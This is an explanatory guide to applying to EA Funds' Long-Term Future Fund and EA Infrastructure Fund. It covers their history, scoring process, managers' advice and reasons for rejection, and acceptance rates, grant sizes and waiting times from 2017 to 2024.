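# Applying to the Long-Term Future Fund and the EA Infrastructure Fund: EA Funds' guidance for applicants

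## The two funds and what they offered applicants, 2017 to 2021

EA Funds is a grantmaking programme of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a non-profit it rejoined in mid-2025. Two of its funds drew applications from people working on AI safety and on the effective altruism community. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) supported work to reduce global catastrophic risks, and in its later years it focused mostly on risks from AI. The EA Infrastructure Fund (EAIF), formerly the EA Meta Fund, aimed to give effective altruist projects more talent, money and knowledge.

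EA Funds closed the LTFF in August 2026 and replaced it with the Transformative AI Fund, according to the notice *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed*. The LTFF's guidance still has some use for people applying elsewhere, because some of its managers said in *Closing the LTFF* (2026) that they planned to keep making grants part-time through other funders.

Effective altruism is a movement whose members use evidence and careful reasoning to work out how to do the most good. Many of them accept longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future deserves very high moral priority.

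### Origins and scope

CEA proposed the funds in February 2017, in *Introducing the EA Funds*, as a service to donors. People who wanted to give effectively but had no time to compare charities would pay into a fund for a cause, and a fund manager would choose the recipients. The proposal included no application process. Nick Beckstead, a CEA trustee, was to run two of the four proposed funds, one for the long-run future and one for movement-building. All the first managers worked for GiveWell, a charity evaluator, or Open Philanthropy, a large foundation. CEA found this reassuring because, at worst, a donation would add to Open Philanthropy's own giving. EA Funds launched on 28 February 2017 as a three-month trial and continued after a review.

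The funds began inviting applications later. The EA Meta Fund, later renamed the EA Infrastructure Fund, invited organisations and individuals to apply for its quarterly distributions using a form. In early 2019, the Long-Term Future Fund accepted applications for about a month, then reopened them for another two weeks after receiving an unexpected donation of about $715,000 (Long-Term Future Fund, 2019).

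By September 2020 the LTFF's official remit covered global catastrophic risks, especially those from advanced AI and pandemics, and the promotion of longtermist ideas. *Apply to EA Funds now* (2020), which Jonas Vollmer wrote while head of EA Funds, gave applicants examples of how they might use a grant. Someone might spend a few months on an open problem in AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend) and write it up in blog posts. A doctoral student might buy time away from teaching.

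The Long-Term Future Fund's grants were more concentrated on AI than its remit suggested. During the fund's question session in December 2020, a commenter objected that its web page made AI and pandemics sound like similar priorities. Vollmer answered that the fund received few applications for work on pandemics, and linked to a spreadsheet of past grants. The commenter sorted the grants and found that AI had received over half the money. Pandemics had received five grants totalling $114,000, about a nineteenth of the AI total. Vollmer agreed with many of the commenter's points and wrote that EA Funds was working on several of them.

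The EAIF's managers wanted to support causes indirectly, by multiplying the effect of other people's direct work. Vollmer's 2020 examples for the fund included professional networks within effective altruism and research into which causes deserve priority. EA Funds' *Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund* page features 2024 grants of about $6,000 for the podcast Hear This Idea and $93,000 towards the first paid chief executive of Effective Altruism Australia.

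### The path of an application

Applicants began by filling in a short online form, which EA Funds said in February 2021 typically took less than a few hours. By 2021 the EAIF's form asked for the project's path to impact, a CV and the names of the people involved, and had room for confidential information. If the managers had questions, they followed up by email or arranged a call.

The funds then screened applications and refused without a full evaluation, or "desk-rejected," those that were out of scope or clearly too weak. Around early 2021, the LTFF desk-rejected roughly 40 percent of its applications, while EA Funds' Animal Welfare Fund desk-rejected fewer than 5 percent.

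The fund assigned each surviving application to one fund manager, known as the principal investigator. All five LTFF managers in 2020 were volunteers. The investigator read the application in detail, often interviewed the applicant, and might contact referees or outside experts. The investigator then wrote a short assessment and scored the application from −5 to +5, where zero meant no impact.

Other managers could add their own scores, and a grant passed if the average was high enough. According to the Long-Term Future Fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* (2023), the average needed had historically been between 2.0 and 2.5. In practice, this threshold served as the fund's funding bar, the expected value per dollar that an application must reach. In the 2020 question session, Vollmer defended averaging because it let an enthusiastic minority get a grant approved. For instance,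 scores of 5, 2 and 1 average about 2.7 and clear a threshold of 2.5, whereas a majority vote would reject the project because two of the three managers scored it below the threshold.

The EAIF used a variant in which its managers had five days by default to vote after the investigator proposed a grant, and the investigator's vote counted double. Often only about two people voted, and the investigator's recommendation usually stood.

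The LTFF changed in the same way. Asya Bergal, who joined it in June 2020 and became its chair in February 2021, described the change in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023) as one from "lively epistemic forum" to "solitary grantmaking machine". By then a single manager evaluated most applications, with Bergal as a second reviewer, so applicants mainly had to convince one person rather than something like the committee applicants faced in 2020.

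The investigator also reviewed the budget. *April 2023: Long-Term Future Fund grant recommendations* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes how this worked for personal stipends. It is a payout report, a fund's public account of the grants it made in a period. The investigator estimated what the applicant would earn for similar work in industry and compared the request with about 70 percent of that figure. If the two were close, the applicant got the amount requested. If they were far apart, the investigator considered an adjustment, more readily downwards than upwards, and the fund's chair and the director of EA Funds reviewed the result.

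The managers' approval was formally only a recommendation. In 2019 CEA still had to check that each grant was compatible with its legal and charitable obligations, a step called due diligence. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund, where some LTFF managers later worked, follows a very similar procedure, and its *Our grantmaking process* reports that almost all approved applications pass this check. An applicant who had reached this stage could be fairly confident of getting the grant, but it was still safer to wait for final confirmation before resigning from a job.

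In June 2021 Vollmer told a prospective applicant that due diligence typically took a week and that EA Funds then paid grants in monthly batches. The money therefore arrived one to six weeks after the decision, typically after three and a half weeks. Applicants who needed it urgently could receive it within days if they sent the paperwork promptly. Recipients later had to submit progress reports on how they had spent the money, and a request for renewal led to a detailed evaluation of their past work.

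### Who could apply, and for what

EA Funds invited applications from individuals, non-profits, academic institutions and other entities, according to a surviving copy of its apply page from about mid-2021. Applicants did not have to be based in the United States or the United Kingdom. EA Funds told anyone unsure about their eligibility to "simply apply". It also mentioned that some people had held back because they expected a refusal, but received money when they eventually applied.

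The LTFF tended to fund individuals, and a questioner in the December session noted that they had received all but one of its November 2020 grants. Oliver Habryka, one of the managers, answered that Open Philanthropy very rarely made grants below about $300,000 and that many donors disliked giving to people without charity status because such gifts were not tax-deductible. CEA was legally set up to make these grants, so the LTFF could fill the gap. Habryka thought that without the other large funders, much more of the money would have gone to established organisations.

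Organisations could still apply. In *EA Funds is more flexible than you might think* (March 2021), Vollmer wrote that the two funds would consider any organisation that Open Philanthropy had not seriously considered, at least for the time being. They would also discuss commitments beyond a single grant.

Formal criteria came later and were loose. In a section of its 2023 payout report, added at its lawyers' request, the fund asked for evidence of the skills the work requires. This could be credentials, past experience or "a particularly remarkable application".

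EA Funds could not pay for everything. The February 2021 call listed two legal limits:

- **An open-ended list of projects.** An applicant could submit several ideas, but EA Funds had to confirm one specific project before it paid.
- **Self-development with mainly private benefit.** The public had to gain more than the individual did. Self-study was eligible when it prepared someone for useful work.

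For-profit ventures could use the same form, and EA Funds would refer them to sympathetic investors. The call directed anyone building a local, regional or national effective altruism group to a separate CEA programme, but by June, Vollmer was listing local groups among what the two funds paid for. Anyone who relied on a page a few months old could easily have ruled themselves out.

The rules on privacy loosened over the same months. In February 2021 an applicant could ask for an anonymised public report, but the fund might insist on a public grant or none. Applicants who wanted no report at all could have their applications referred to private donors if they were good enough. By June the funds themselves were offering anonymous grants without public reporting, and the apply page told applicants to select whichever option they preferred. Bergal had pushed for this at the LTFF, believing it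 brought in better opportunities, but conceded that the public would learn less about how the fund spent its money. Between January 2022 and April 2023, 52 LTFF recipients, with grants totalling $1.41 million, asked not to have a public report.

### Grant sizes and promised decision times

EA Funds changed its published limits on grant size several times. Before September 2020, the minimum grant was $10,000 and the maximum, with rare exceptions, was $100,000. Vollmer's call for applications that month lowered the minimum to $1,000 and raised the maximum to $250,000. The maximum rose again in June 2021 with Vollmer's *You can now apply to EA Funds anytime! (LTFF & EAIF only)*. An old copy of EA Funds' front page gives different figures. It advertises a vacancy for a full-time LTFF chair, so it dates from 2023 or soon after.

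| Page | Typical grant | Outer limits | Promised decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vollmer, September 2020 | Smaller grants preferred | $1,000 to $250,000 | By mid-November |
| Vollmer, June 2021 | No figure | $1,000 to $500,000, more in some cases | Most within 21 days, all within 42 |
| EA Funds apply page, about mid-2021 | $5,000 to $200,000 | $1,000 to above $500,000 | Within six weeks, typically three |
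| EA Funds front page, 2023 or soon after | $5,000 to $100,000 | $1,000 to above $300,000 | Usually within 21 days |

The top of one "typical" range is twice the top of the other, and neither page explains how EA Funds arrived at its figure. The ranges are best read as showing what would look normal on the form, and applicants did not have to stay within them.

The promised times cover only the period from submission to decision. Adding Vollmer's payment figures brings the total time from submission to receiving the money to about six and a half weeks in a typical case and twelve in a slow one. These were targets, and in later years actual waits often exceeded them.

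### From fixed rounds to applications at any time

Until mid-2021 both funds reviewed applications mainly in rounds. When Bergal joined the LTFF, it ran three rounds a year, each with about 50 applications and about $450,000 in grants. Vollmer explained in March 2021 that rounds saved the managers some effort per application. However, under the September 2020 rules, a person who missed the deadline could expect an answer around five months later. The funds considered urgent requests between rounds, but Vollmer warned in 2020 that these were less likely to succeed. In the March 2021 post, Vollmer was much more encouraging, writing that a project that would have a very large impact if it got money within three days, and none otherwise, had a high chance of getting it.

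On 17 June 2021, Vollmer announced that both funds had dropped their application rounds. Applicants could now apply at any time, and the longest promised wait fell from about five months to 42 days. EA Funds also began accepting suggestions of other people to support, though it expected to follow up on only a few.

Josh Jacobson, who disclosed having received LTFF money, commented under the announcement that some people had wanted to apply, found no round open, and done work they considered less valuable instead. Bergal, who had pushed for the change, later guessed that it had been "a pretty big boost to the fund's impact", because the LTFF now saw projects that never reached funders with fixed rounds or narrower interests. Neither was impartial, but both were well placed to know, and their account is plausible because a person choosing between a job offer and an independent project can rarely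 wait five months. The change also gave the fund's part-time managers many more separate deadlines to track.

People could apply at any time, but when an academic asked whether the funds would commit money a year ahead, Vollmer expected that they would usually prefer to wait six to twelve months and see how the project developed, unless there was a convincing reason to decide sooner. Max Daniel of the EAIF and Evan Hubinger of the LTFF were more open to committing early, and Vollmer agreed that the long lead times in academia were a good enough reason to do so.

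In a comment on *You can talk to EA Funds before applying* (2021), someone seeking funding for an economics PhD pointed out that EA Funds promised on its website to decide within six weeks, while the February call still listed the old fixed deadlines, including one the next day. EA Funds eventually marked those dates as obsolete.

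## Fund managers' advice and their reasons for rejection, 2020 to 2023

EA Funds' official pages covered who could apply and for how much, but gave little advice on what to write. Individual managers gave much of the missing advice in posts and comments on the Effective Altruism Forum. They wrote in a personal capacity and sometimes disagreed, so their advice had less authority than the official terms, but it is probably a better guide to how they made decisions.

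### Michael Aird's advice

Michael Aird (2021) wrote the most practical guide, *Things I often tell people about applying to EA Funds*. Aird, a guest manager at the EAIF, expected most of the advice to apply to the LTFF too, but warned that the post was unofficial and that colleagues had not properly checked it.

Aird mainly advised people to apply, saying that writing the application should take under two hours and that some successful applicants had spent ten minutes on it. At the Long-Term Future Fund's question session in December 2020, Vollmer had first suggested 30 to 60 minutes for a well-developed project, then revised this to between one and four hours. These figures exclude the time it takes to work out the project.

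Aird treated the application as the start of a conversation, so applicants could leave some questions open if they said so, and the manager would write back if the answers mattered. They could also ask for several levels of funding, for example $3,000 for a laptop as the priority and another $10,000 for a further project. Managers sometimes approved more than the applicant had requested. If they preferred a smaller version, they would usually suggest it, unless the request was so large that it implied bad judgement.

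Applicants unsure whether an idea would work could propose a pilot, and those with no settled idea could ask for a planning grant, which paid for a few weeks of developing proposals before a larger application. Aird thought applicants should spend at most five minutes choosing between the EAIF and the LTFF, since the chairs passed misdirected applications to each other.

Aird also recommended applying to other funders and telling each one about the other applications. In one case the EAIF and Open Philanthropy both approved the same applicant and then agreed who would pay for what. Aird advised applicants in a hurry to explain how urgent the decision was and why. Aird expected them to get an answer within two weeks, but answers took longer as the LTFF's workload grew.

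In *You can talk to EA Funds before applying*, Evan Hubinger of the LTFF offered to hear from anyone who had an idea but didn't plan to apply. Hubinger was often excited about requests for savings to cover a career change, for spending that would free up working time, or for the freedom to switch projects during a grant, but rarely saw them.

In April 2022 Aird added in the comments that a fund might reject an application quickly, and without feedback, because the project's scope, steps or theory of change (how the work would lead to the intended benefit) were not clear enough. This corrected the original post, which had said that managers were unlikely to turn down a promising idea merely because some points were unclear. The safer reading is that an applicant could leave the project's budget or length open, but had to explain what the project was and why it would help. Aird now suggested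 showing a draft to knowledgeable people who were less busy than the grantmakers.

### Asya Bergal's reasons for rejection

Someone at the December 2020 session asked why the LTFF most often rejected applications. One manager said they were irrelevant, as when an applicant wanted money for a local recycling charity. Bergal gave two reasons for rejecting applications that weren't such obvious misfits. In most cases, Bergal thought the project would do too little for the long-term future even if the applicant carried it out well. In a minority, there was too little evidence that the applicant would do so. Often a project seemed good but weaker than others the fund wanted to support.

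Bergal then listed problems that had come up more than once. Five concerned the project:

- It would help in the medium term but not the long term.
- It asked a question that did not seem important.
- It asked a good question but used an unpromising method.
- It tackled a problem at the wrong point, because the real bottleneck lay elsewhere.
- It involved writing for an audience that would probably not receive the work well.

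The other three concerned the applicant. Some projects were worth funding only if someone executed them exceptionally well, and the applicant had neither a track record nor a referee whose judgement Bergal trusted. Some applicants had done weak research on topics similar to those they proposed to study. Others wanted to do movement-building, but several people had reported bad experiences with them.

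Strong credentials did not make up for a poorly chosen project. Vollmer told the same session that the fund had rejected experienced professionals and professors, one with tens of thousands of citations, because their plans seemed designed for some goal other than improving the long-term future. Another manager assumed that most projects would not improve the long-term future and needed significant evidence to believe that a particular one would. When applicants did not explain how their project would have an impact, Vollmer tried to work out the case for it and usually concluded that there wasn't one.

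Bergal judged people moving into AI safety more leniently. When a commenter with a physics background asked whether they would need a record in the field, Bergal did not expect one. Bergal thought paying a smart person to test their fit for AI safety was a really good use of money, because a small grant might buy a whole career of research if the person turned out to be good. For these applicants, Bergal looked at how impressive their work was by the standards of their own field, what their referees thought, and whether the proposal made sense and showed an understanding of the topic. Bergal also gave a lot of weight to a conversation with the applicant.

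The fund was less lenient with renewals. Adam Gleave, another LTFF manager, explained that it deliberately backed projects that would probably fail and did not want to keep funding those that had failed. Gleave also doubted that most people do great work on their own, and wanted a compelling case that no organisation would suit the applicant. Some colleagues were keener on independent research.

### Was it the project or the person?

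Linchuan Zhang joined the LTFF as a part-time guest manager in January 2022. In *Some unfun lessons I learned as a junior grantmaker*, Zhang (2022) wrote that among projects the fund seriously considered, most rejections were because of the person or the fit between the person and the project. The applicant might lack general competence, or be good at other things but poorly suited to the project. Zhang also allowed that the fund might have vetted the applicant badly.

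On this view, a few rejections for a certain topic or country more likely meant that nobody suitable had applied yet, and people were wrong to conclude that the LTFF did not fund it. At the EA Infrastructure Fund's question session in June 2021, one manager had similarly said that when they rejected someone who wanted a salary for research, it was usually because the person seemed unlikely to be good at it. The manager thought it unhealthy for the movement to pay people to "flail around unsuccessfully", whatever the expected value of the research.

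A simple formula helps compare Bergal's account with Zhang's. Suppose the applicant has probability p of doing a project well, in which case it does good V, and otherwise it does harm H. Its expected value is pV − (1 − p)H, which the fund weighs against the cost. No manager wrote the decision down this way, and the formula leaves out middling results. In these terms, Bergal's usual reason for rejection amounts to a low V and Zhang's to a low p.

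The two accounts partly describe different stages. Bergal excluded only obvious misfits, while Zhang's claim covered the projects that managers were "seriously considering". Zhang would not have been surprised if the fund had desk-rejected more than half of all applications for having no plausible story about the long-term future. A proposal on an unimportant question might therefore count towards Bergal's majority but fall outside Zhang's claim.

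Zhang and Bergal may also have put the same fault under different headings. Zhang gave a poorly scoped research project as an example of poor fit, because the applicant might make an excellent entrepreneur. Bergal could have filed the same application under unpromising methods. Some real disagreement probably remains, since the two judged different applications in different years, and neither published a count. Zhang later said that most projects fail because the expected outcomes do not justify the expense, but this does not resolve the question, since either a low V or a low p would reduce the expected outcomes.

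### Zhang's anonymised cases

*Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* (Zhang, 2023) describes actual rejections. Adverse selection here means that other funders may have already examined and declined a well-known project that is still looking for money. Zhang changed some details, merged some cases, and chose many of them because they involved a risk of harm, so the list is weak evidence of how common each problem was.

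An academic proposed research in an area that none of the managers knew. Zhang consulted a respected scientist in a neighbouring field, who explained that the supposedly new line of research was common. Zhang later classed this as a problem of character more than competence, presumably because the applicant had misdescribed the work. Another application had plenty of buzzwords and several endorsements, but after discussing it the managers could not tell how the work differed from ordinary research on making AI more capable. Funding such research could increase the risks from AI that the fund was trying to reduce.

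Two of the reasons for rejection applied to people the LTFF had already funded. Some had produced no results and had not explained why. Others had produced mediocre results, which Zhang thought might be the most common reason on the list. In other cases, Zhang found credible evidence of problems such as plagiarism, faked data or broken contracts.

Zhang described one case as a mistake. An applicant's history contained a few minor warning signs, and while Zhang was looking into them, another funder made the grant, apparently without the same checks. Zhang later followed up and was reasonably sure that none of the worries had come true. The checks had taken time and could have left the applicant without the money.

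### Why applicants rarely got feedback

Most rejected applicants did not get feedback this specific. In Zhang's *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*, a manager admitted that the fund rarely gave rejected applicants any feedback and gave successful applicants only a limited amount.

Managers seldom gave detailed feedback, partly because they had little time. According to *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, they generally worked three to ten hours a week for the fund, while applications rose from 211 in 2020 to 878 in the year to March 2023. Zhang also argued in a 2022 post that detailed feedback was seldom worth giving, because quick comments rarely improve someone's plans and applicants may take them too seriously when they come from a funder. Helping properly takes several calls, and even then a rejected project rarely becomes one of the best. Zhang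 thought the time was better spent finding and making excellent grants.

Some commenters were not convinced, and one suggested that managers tick a reason on a short menu, such as "confusing" or "possibly harmful". Another wanted every rejection to come with a list of the ten most common reasons. The reply was that giving a reason takes time mainly because managers have to word it so that it doesn't anger the applicant. Zhang added that the reason managers would tick most often is that the applicant seems wrong for the job, which is hard to say politely.

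One applicant spent roughly 50 hours on proposals, received about four rejections without feedback, and planned to try again. The applicant pointed out that knowing the reason might lead to a better application or none at all, and either would save the fund time. This seems right for rejections over scope or clarity, where a one-sentence explanation would offend almost nobody. The argument is less persuasive when the manager doubts the applicant's ability or has heard something in confidence.

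Another commenter thought Zhang's position was hard to reconcile with the invitation to treat a quick application as the start of a conversation. Someone replied that promising ideas deserve discussion, unlike hopeless ones. That is a reasonable use of managers' time, but it meant the conversation often ended at the first message. In 2023 Zhang recalled writing fairly elaborate feedback for one applicant before being talked out of sending it, probably for good reasons. Zhang would have liked to give more feedback if the fund had about three times the staff capacity, but considered faster decisions a higher priority.

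### What funders told each other

Applicants who followed Aird's advice and approached several funders could also expect those funders to share information. Some donors had told an LTFF manager that they backed a project because they were confident the LTFF would fund it, but in several cases the LTFF had already rejected it. Scott Alexander, a blogger who also makes grants, asked why funders did not share a private channel. Zhang replied that they were working on one. Caleb Parikh, who led EA Funds, added that the LTFF and one team at Open Philanthropy had exchanged information semi-systematically for about a year, though data protection made this difficult for most applications.

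A commenter called Yellow objected that Zhang's reasons for not publishing rejections also applied to private channels between funders, which can likewise expose applicants' private information and turn one manager's subjective judgement into accepted fact. Yellow thought funders should publicly denounce serious misconduct, such as faked data, and in most other cases let each other judge independently. Another commenter was uncomfortable with funders telling each other things they would not tell the applicant.

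Zhang accepted that one funder should not tell another that a proposal had fallen below its bar for funding, that someone's public work was poor, or that a project had stalled because of a family tragedy disclosed in confidence. But Zhang thought a funder should pass on serious concerns about character, judgements of work that the other funder could not see, and expert opinions from fields the other funder did not know.

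These limits answer much of Yellow's objection, but they don't help an applicant who never hears the accusation. If Zhang's unfounded worries had reached the other funder in time, the applicant might have lost that grant too.

Concealing a rejection was risky for applicants and probably unnecessary. At the September 2023 session, a manager who also worked at Open Philanthropy warned against assuming that a project was poor value just because Open Philanthropy had not funded it. Open Philanthropy's grantmakers were also short of time.

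### Reapplying

The LTFF allowed people to reapply. Asked in December 2020 whether an earlier rejection would count against an applicant who returned with more evidence, a manager answered that such a person was at least as likely to succeed as a first-time applicant with the same application. By September 2023 the advice was more guarded, and applicants could reapply if their application was now "substantially more competitive". Those still waiting for a decision could email an update, or link to a document and revise it.

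In 2022, Aird said that applicants rejected without an explanation could ask the fund for one, seek comments elsewhere, rethink the project and apply again. The fund managers never ranked the changes applicants could make, but their reasons for rejection suggest an order.

An application should first make clear to a stranger what the applicant will do and how it would help. The second concern is whether the project is worth doing. If it isn't, better writing won't fix it, and the applicant needs a different question or method. The third is evidence of ability, for which a small finished piece of work is probably worth more than another paragraph about motivation. Previous grantees should begin with what their grant achieved, especially if it achieved very little.

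A rejection could also be wrong. In September 2023, one fund manager compared the decisions to noisy college admissions and advised applicants who still believed in their project to pursue it in their own time or with other funding.

### An invented application, before and after

In this invented example, a physicist who wants to move into AI safety writes: "I would like $72,000 to spend a year researching deception in language models. I have a doctorate and have read widely about alignment. I will publish my findings online."

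A manager who shared Bergal's enthusiasm for career changers might still arrange a call. But the application states no specific question or method and gives no reason to expect useful results, so it could get the quick rejection Aird described. The table compares it with a stronger version.

| Part | Weak version | Stronger version |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Deception in language models | Does a detector that catches a model's false answers to trivia questions also work on medical advice? |
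| Use | None given | Developers could learn whether such a detector is safe to rely on outside the setting where they tested it |
| Earlier work | "Read widely" | Names the two closest studies and explains that both tested only trivia |
| Plan | A year of research | A three-month pilot on two freely available models |
| Applicant | Doctorate in physics | Also reproduced one of the two studies and links to the code; an alignment researcher has agreed to advise and act as a referee |
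| Budget | $72,000 | $6,000 for a month of planning, $18,000 for the pilot, or $36,000 for six months |
| Next step | None given | Publishes either result; asks for more money only if the detector does much worse on medical advice |
| Other funders and timing | Not mentioned | Has also applied to Open Philanthropy; must answer a job offer in five weeks |

The question and its use matter most, because they address Bergal's most common reason for rejection. The entry on earlier work helps applicants avoid the mistake of Zhang's academic, who presented a common line of research as new. At the September 2023 session, a manager was equally concerned by applicants who did not know the existing work and by those who knew it but could not explain what their own project would add. A project did not have to be original, but applicants had to be open about this. They could argue, for example, that a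 topic had received two years of work and deserved ten.

Reproducing a study addresses Zhang's doubt about fit better than the doctorate does, because it is a small sample of the work. It might take a few weekends, in addition to the hour or two needed for the application form. The smaller budgets let a manager who is only half convinced pay for a test.

A manager might still reject the stronger version, thinking that developers already know these detectors are unreliable and that the difficulty is getting them to act on it. The physicist would then need a different project, and further work on this application would be wasted.

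## Acceptance rates, grant sizes and waiting times, 2022 to 2024

Applicants' chances fell sharply between 2022 and 2024. The table gives each acceptance rate with and then without desk rejections. The LTFF figures come from Bergal and colleagues and from *May 2023 to March 2024* by Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024). The EAIF figures come from *June 2023* by Barnes and Zhang (2023) and *March 2024* by Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024). The desk-rejection shares and mean grants are calculated from the totals in these sources.

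| Fund and period | Accepted, counting desk rejections | Accepted, leaving them out | Desk-rejected | Grants | Total | Mean grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTFF, January 2022 to April 2023 | 37.4% | 50.0% | About 25% | 327 | $12.16M | $37,200 |
| LTFF, May 2023 to March 2024 | 159 of 825 (19.3%) | 159 of 672 (23.7%) | 153 (18.5%) | 141 | $5.36M | $38,000 |
| EAIF, 2022 | 264 of 595 (44.4%) | 264 of 518 (51.0%) | 77 (12.9%) | 264 | $11.27M | $42,700 |
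| EAIF, January to early June 2023 | 83 of 246 (33.7%) | 83 of 194 (42.8%) | 52 (21.1%) | 83 | $2.08M | $25,100 |
| EAIF, mid-June 2023 to March 2024 | 49 of 266 (18.4%) | 49 of 173 (28.3%) | 93 (35.0%) | 41 | $1.39M | $33,800 |

The EAIF amounts for 2022 and early 2023 are what its managers recommended, while the other rows show what the funds had paid. The difference matters a little because by the end of March 2024, the LTFF had not paid 18 of its 159 approved grants and the EAIF had not paid 8 of its 49. Some of these unpaid grants were still going through due diligence.

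Bergal's own count for the year to March 2023 was 263 grants from 878 applications, a lower rate of 30 percent. The 878 probably include pending and withdrawn applications, which an acceptance rate leaves out.

These rates don't give an individual applicant's odds, because they also depend on the mix of applicants. For September to December 2021, Daniel, Hutchinson and colleagues reported that the EAIF had accepted 78.5 percent of applications, compared with just under 71 percent in the four months before and after. They suspected that the fund had received more applications than usual from university groups, which tended to do well. Even if a fund always approved 90 percent of university groups and 60 percent of other applicants, its overall rate would be 75 percent when groups sent half of the applications and 63 percent when they sent a tenth.

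Someone with a serious project within the fund's scope might reasonably use the higher rate, but when the funding bar rises, more applications fall far enough below it to be desk-rejected.

### The rising funding bar

Lack of money explains much of the decline. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founders had been major donors to longtermist projects, collapsed in November 2022. The LTFF then raised its funding threshold because the whole field had less money. According to the fund, an application needed an average score of 2.0 before November 2022, 2.5 from then until July 2023, and 2.9 in August 2023. An application with scores of 5, 2 and 1, which average about 2.7, would have passed in June 2023 but failed in August.

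Bergal and colleagues estimated that the first increase would have ruled out 28 percent of the fund's grants from earlier in 2022, assuming that managers scored consistently. This alone would reduce a 50 percent acceptance rate to 36 percent, but the actual rate fell to 23.7 percent. The second increase probably accounts for much of the remaining drop. A decline in application quality is a less likely explanation, because the managers thought quality had gone up.

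In early July 2023 the LTFF had about $993,000 in reserve and was spending about $1 million a month. It put on hold roughly the lowest-ranked 40 percent of the grants above its bar. Bergal expected to make several of them once the fund had raised more money.

The fund does not seem to have told everyone who was waiting. One person who had applied at the end of April read about the policy on the Effective Altruism Forum and could not tell whether it affected them. They had emailed the fund twice in four months without a reply. Someone from the fund apologised and said that an explanation should have just arrived.

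The funding bar peaked around September 2023. Donors then gave more, with Open Philanthropy adding two dollars for each dollar they gave, and by March 2024 the bar had returned to about its early 2023 level. Zhang and colleagues wrote that grants just below the old bar should now be just above the new one. Some people could therefore have succeeded by resubmitting the same application, despite the fund's advice to improve it first, but they had little way of knowing this.

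The bar for funding also varied by topic. In the same period, the LTFF became stricter about mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their answers, because other funders had become more interested in it. The EAIF was moving away from projects that built a movement around a single cause and towards projects promoting the general principles of effective altruism.

### Projects just above and below the bar

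In August 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund published invented projects to show donors what additional money would buy. Parikh ranked the previous six months of applications by average score and added up their costs from the highest score down. Parikh and Zhang then picked applications at random from each funding level, and Zhang altered and blended them to hide the applicants' identities.

| Money available for six months | Invented project | When the LTFF would probably have funded it |
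|---|---|---|
| $1 million | Four months for a physics PhD student to move into AI safety ($7,500) | Even with a threshold of 2.9 |
| $5 million | Nine months for a gifted machine learning graduate to work on safety evaluations with a senior researcher ($75,000) | With a threshold of 2.5, and perhaps 2.9 |
| $7.5 million | A year in a new research area for a computer science PhD whose earlier LTFF grant had produced no substantial results ($85,000) | Only with a threshold of 2.0 |
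| $10 million | A master's degree in conflict and security, focusing on AI ($75,000) | At no point in the fund's history |

Zhang also described a typical borderline applicant, who is finishing or has just finished a degree at a highly selective university and wants six to twelve months of funding for independent research. A mentor may be excited about the project, but the fund's managers are not. The applicant has gone to reading groups or conferences and seems more competent than average, but nothing about them is exceptional. Zhang thought the median application of this kind would be just above the bar of 2.0 and a bit below 2.5. The same person might therefore have been funded in mid-2022 but rejected a year later. More signs of dedication or a better track record would have helped their application, and evidence of deceit would have hurt it.

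These examples are a rough guide. Managers scored precisely only when an application was near the threshold, and the short descriptions leave out most of what they knew about the applicant. The fund advised against tailoring applications to resemble the higher tiers, since it didn't expect this to improve applicants' chances.

The EA Infrastructure Fund's *What do Marginal Grants at EAIF Look Like?* (2023) uses the same method. With $1 million for six months, the fund would pay $12,000 for a national coordinator in Colombia. It would need closer to $5 million to pay $15,000 for six months of shared office space in a European city, and closer to $10 million to pay $10,000 for a new Vietnamese group's social media. The cheapest of the three projects therefore had the lowest priority. These examples were not strict rules. The EAIF had about $1.5 million when Zhang published them, but it granted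 $23,000 towards an office in Amsterdam between June 2023 and March 2024.

By late 2024, applicants near the Long-Term Future Fund's bar could have strong records. *The Grant Decision Boundary*, a post by the fund, describes invented projects at or just below that bar. One is a $6,000 weekend project by someone who had published at major machine learning venues. Another is a $105,000 plan for DNA synthesis screening by someone who had advised government agencies and proposed guidelines that international consortiums adopted. A commenter complained that the post didn't reveal which projects had passed.

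### How much people received

The mean LTFF grant hardly changed while the acceptance rate halved. The fund dealt with the shortage mainly by making fewer grants rather than smaller ones.

Among 94 individually listed LTFF grants dated May 2023 to February 2024, the median is about $25,000, well below the mean. These grants range from $500 for a laptop to $200,000 for a year of alignment research. The payout reports don't include a median, but EA Funds listed most of the LTFF's later grants individually.

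In 2022, applicants to the EAIF requested $77.8 million, an average of about $131,000 each. The fund approved 44 percent of the applications but only about 14 percent of the money requested. A few very large requests could account for much of this gap, so it does not prove that a moderately large request was a mistake.

Managers also gave some applicants more or less than they requested. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked the EAIF for $29,600 to survey the effective altruism community and received $15,000, because the managers hoped that organisations with a direct use for the results would pay the rest. A student group in Birmingham asked for $5,025 to run a conference and received $10,000. In late 2023, a commenter asked whether the LTFF ever offered less money to bring a project above its funding bar, and was told that it did so fairly regularly.

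The LTFF's benchmark for personal stipends was 70 percent of industry pay in the place where the applicant planned to work. Habryka, who called this "industry stipend minus 30%", wanted applicants to be able to work out a reasonable figure themselves. Habryka thought that many talented people would go into industry if stipends were much lower, and that much higher stipends would attract people who wanted easy money with little supervision.

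Habryka also thought self-employed people should get 20 to 40 percent more than employees, to cover costs such as health insurance and payroll taxes. For someone who could earn $150,000 in industry, the 30 percent discount gives a benchmark of $105,000 a year, or $52,500 for six months. Adding the self-employment allowance would raise the annual figure to between $126,000 and $147,000, the top of which is almost the full industry salary. Habryka did not say whether the discount already accounted for the allowance, so $105,000 is the safer reading.

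After FTX collapsed, Habryka was unsure whether the fund should keep paying this much. If it paid less, it would lose some talented people, but projects could more easily survive a sudden loss of funding. Parikh defended the existing level in the same payout report, pointing out that some grantees could earn over $400,000 a year doing similar research at AI companies.

### How long people waited

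EA Funds told applicants that they would usually hear back within 21 days, but the LTFF's median response time from January 2022 to April 2023 was 29 days. In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, Bergal gave a mean of 54 days over the fund's whole history but called that figure very unstable.

A few long delays can produce a gap this large. Suppose seven applicants wait 10, 15, 21, 29, 35, 48 and 220 days. The median is 29 days and the mean is 54. If the last applicant had waited 60 days, the median would still be 29, but the mean would be about 31.

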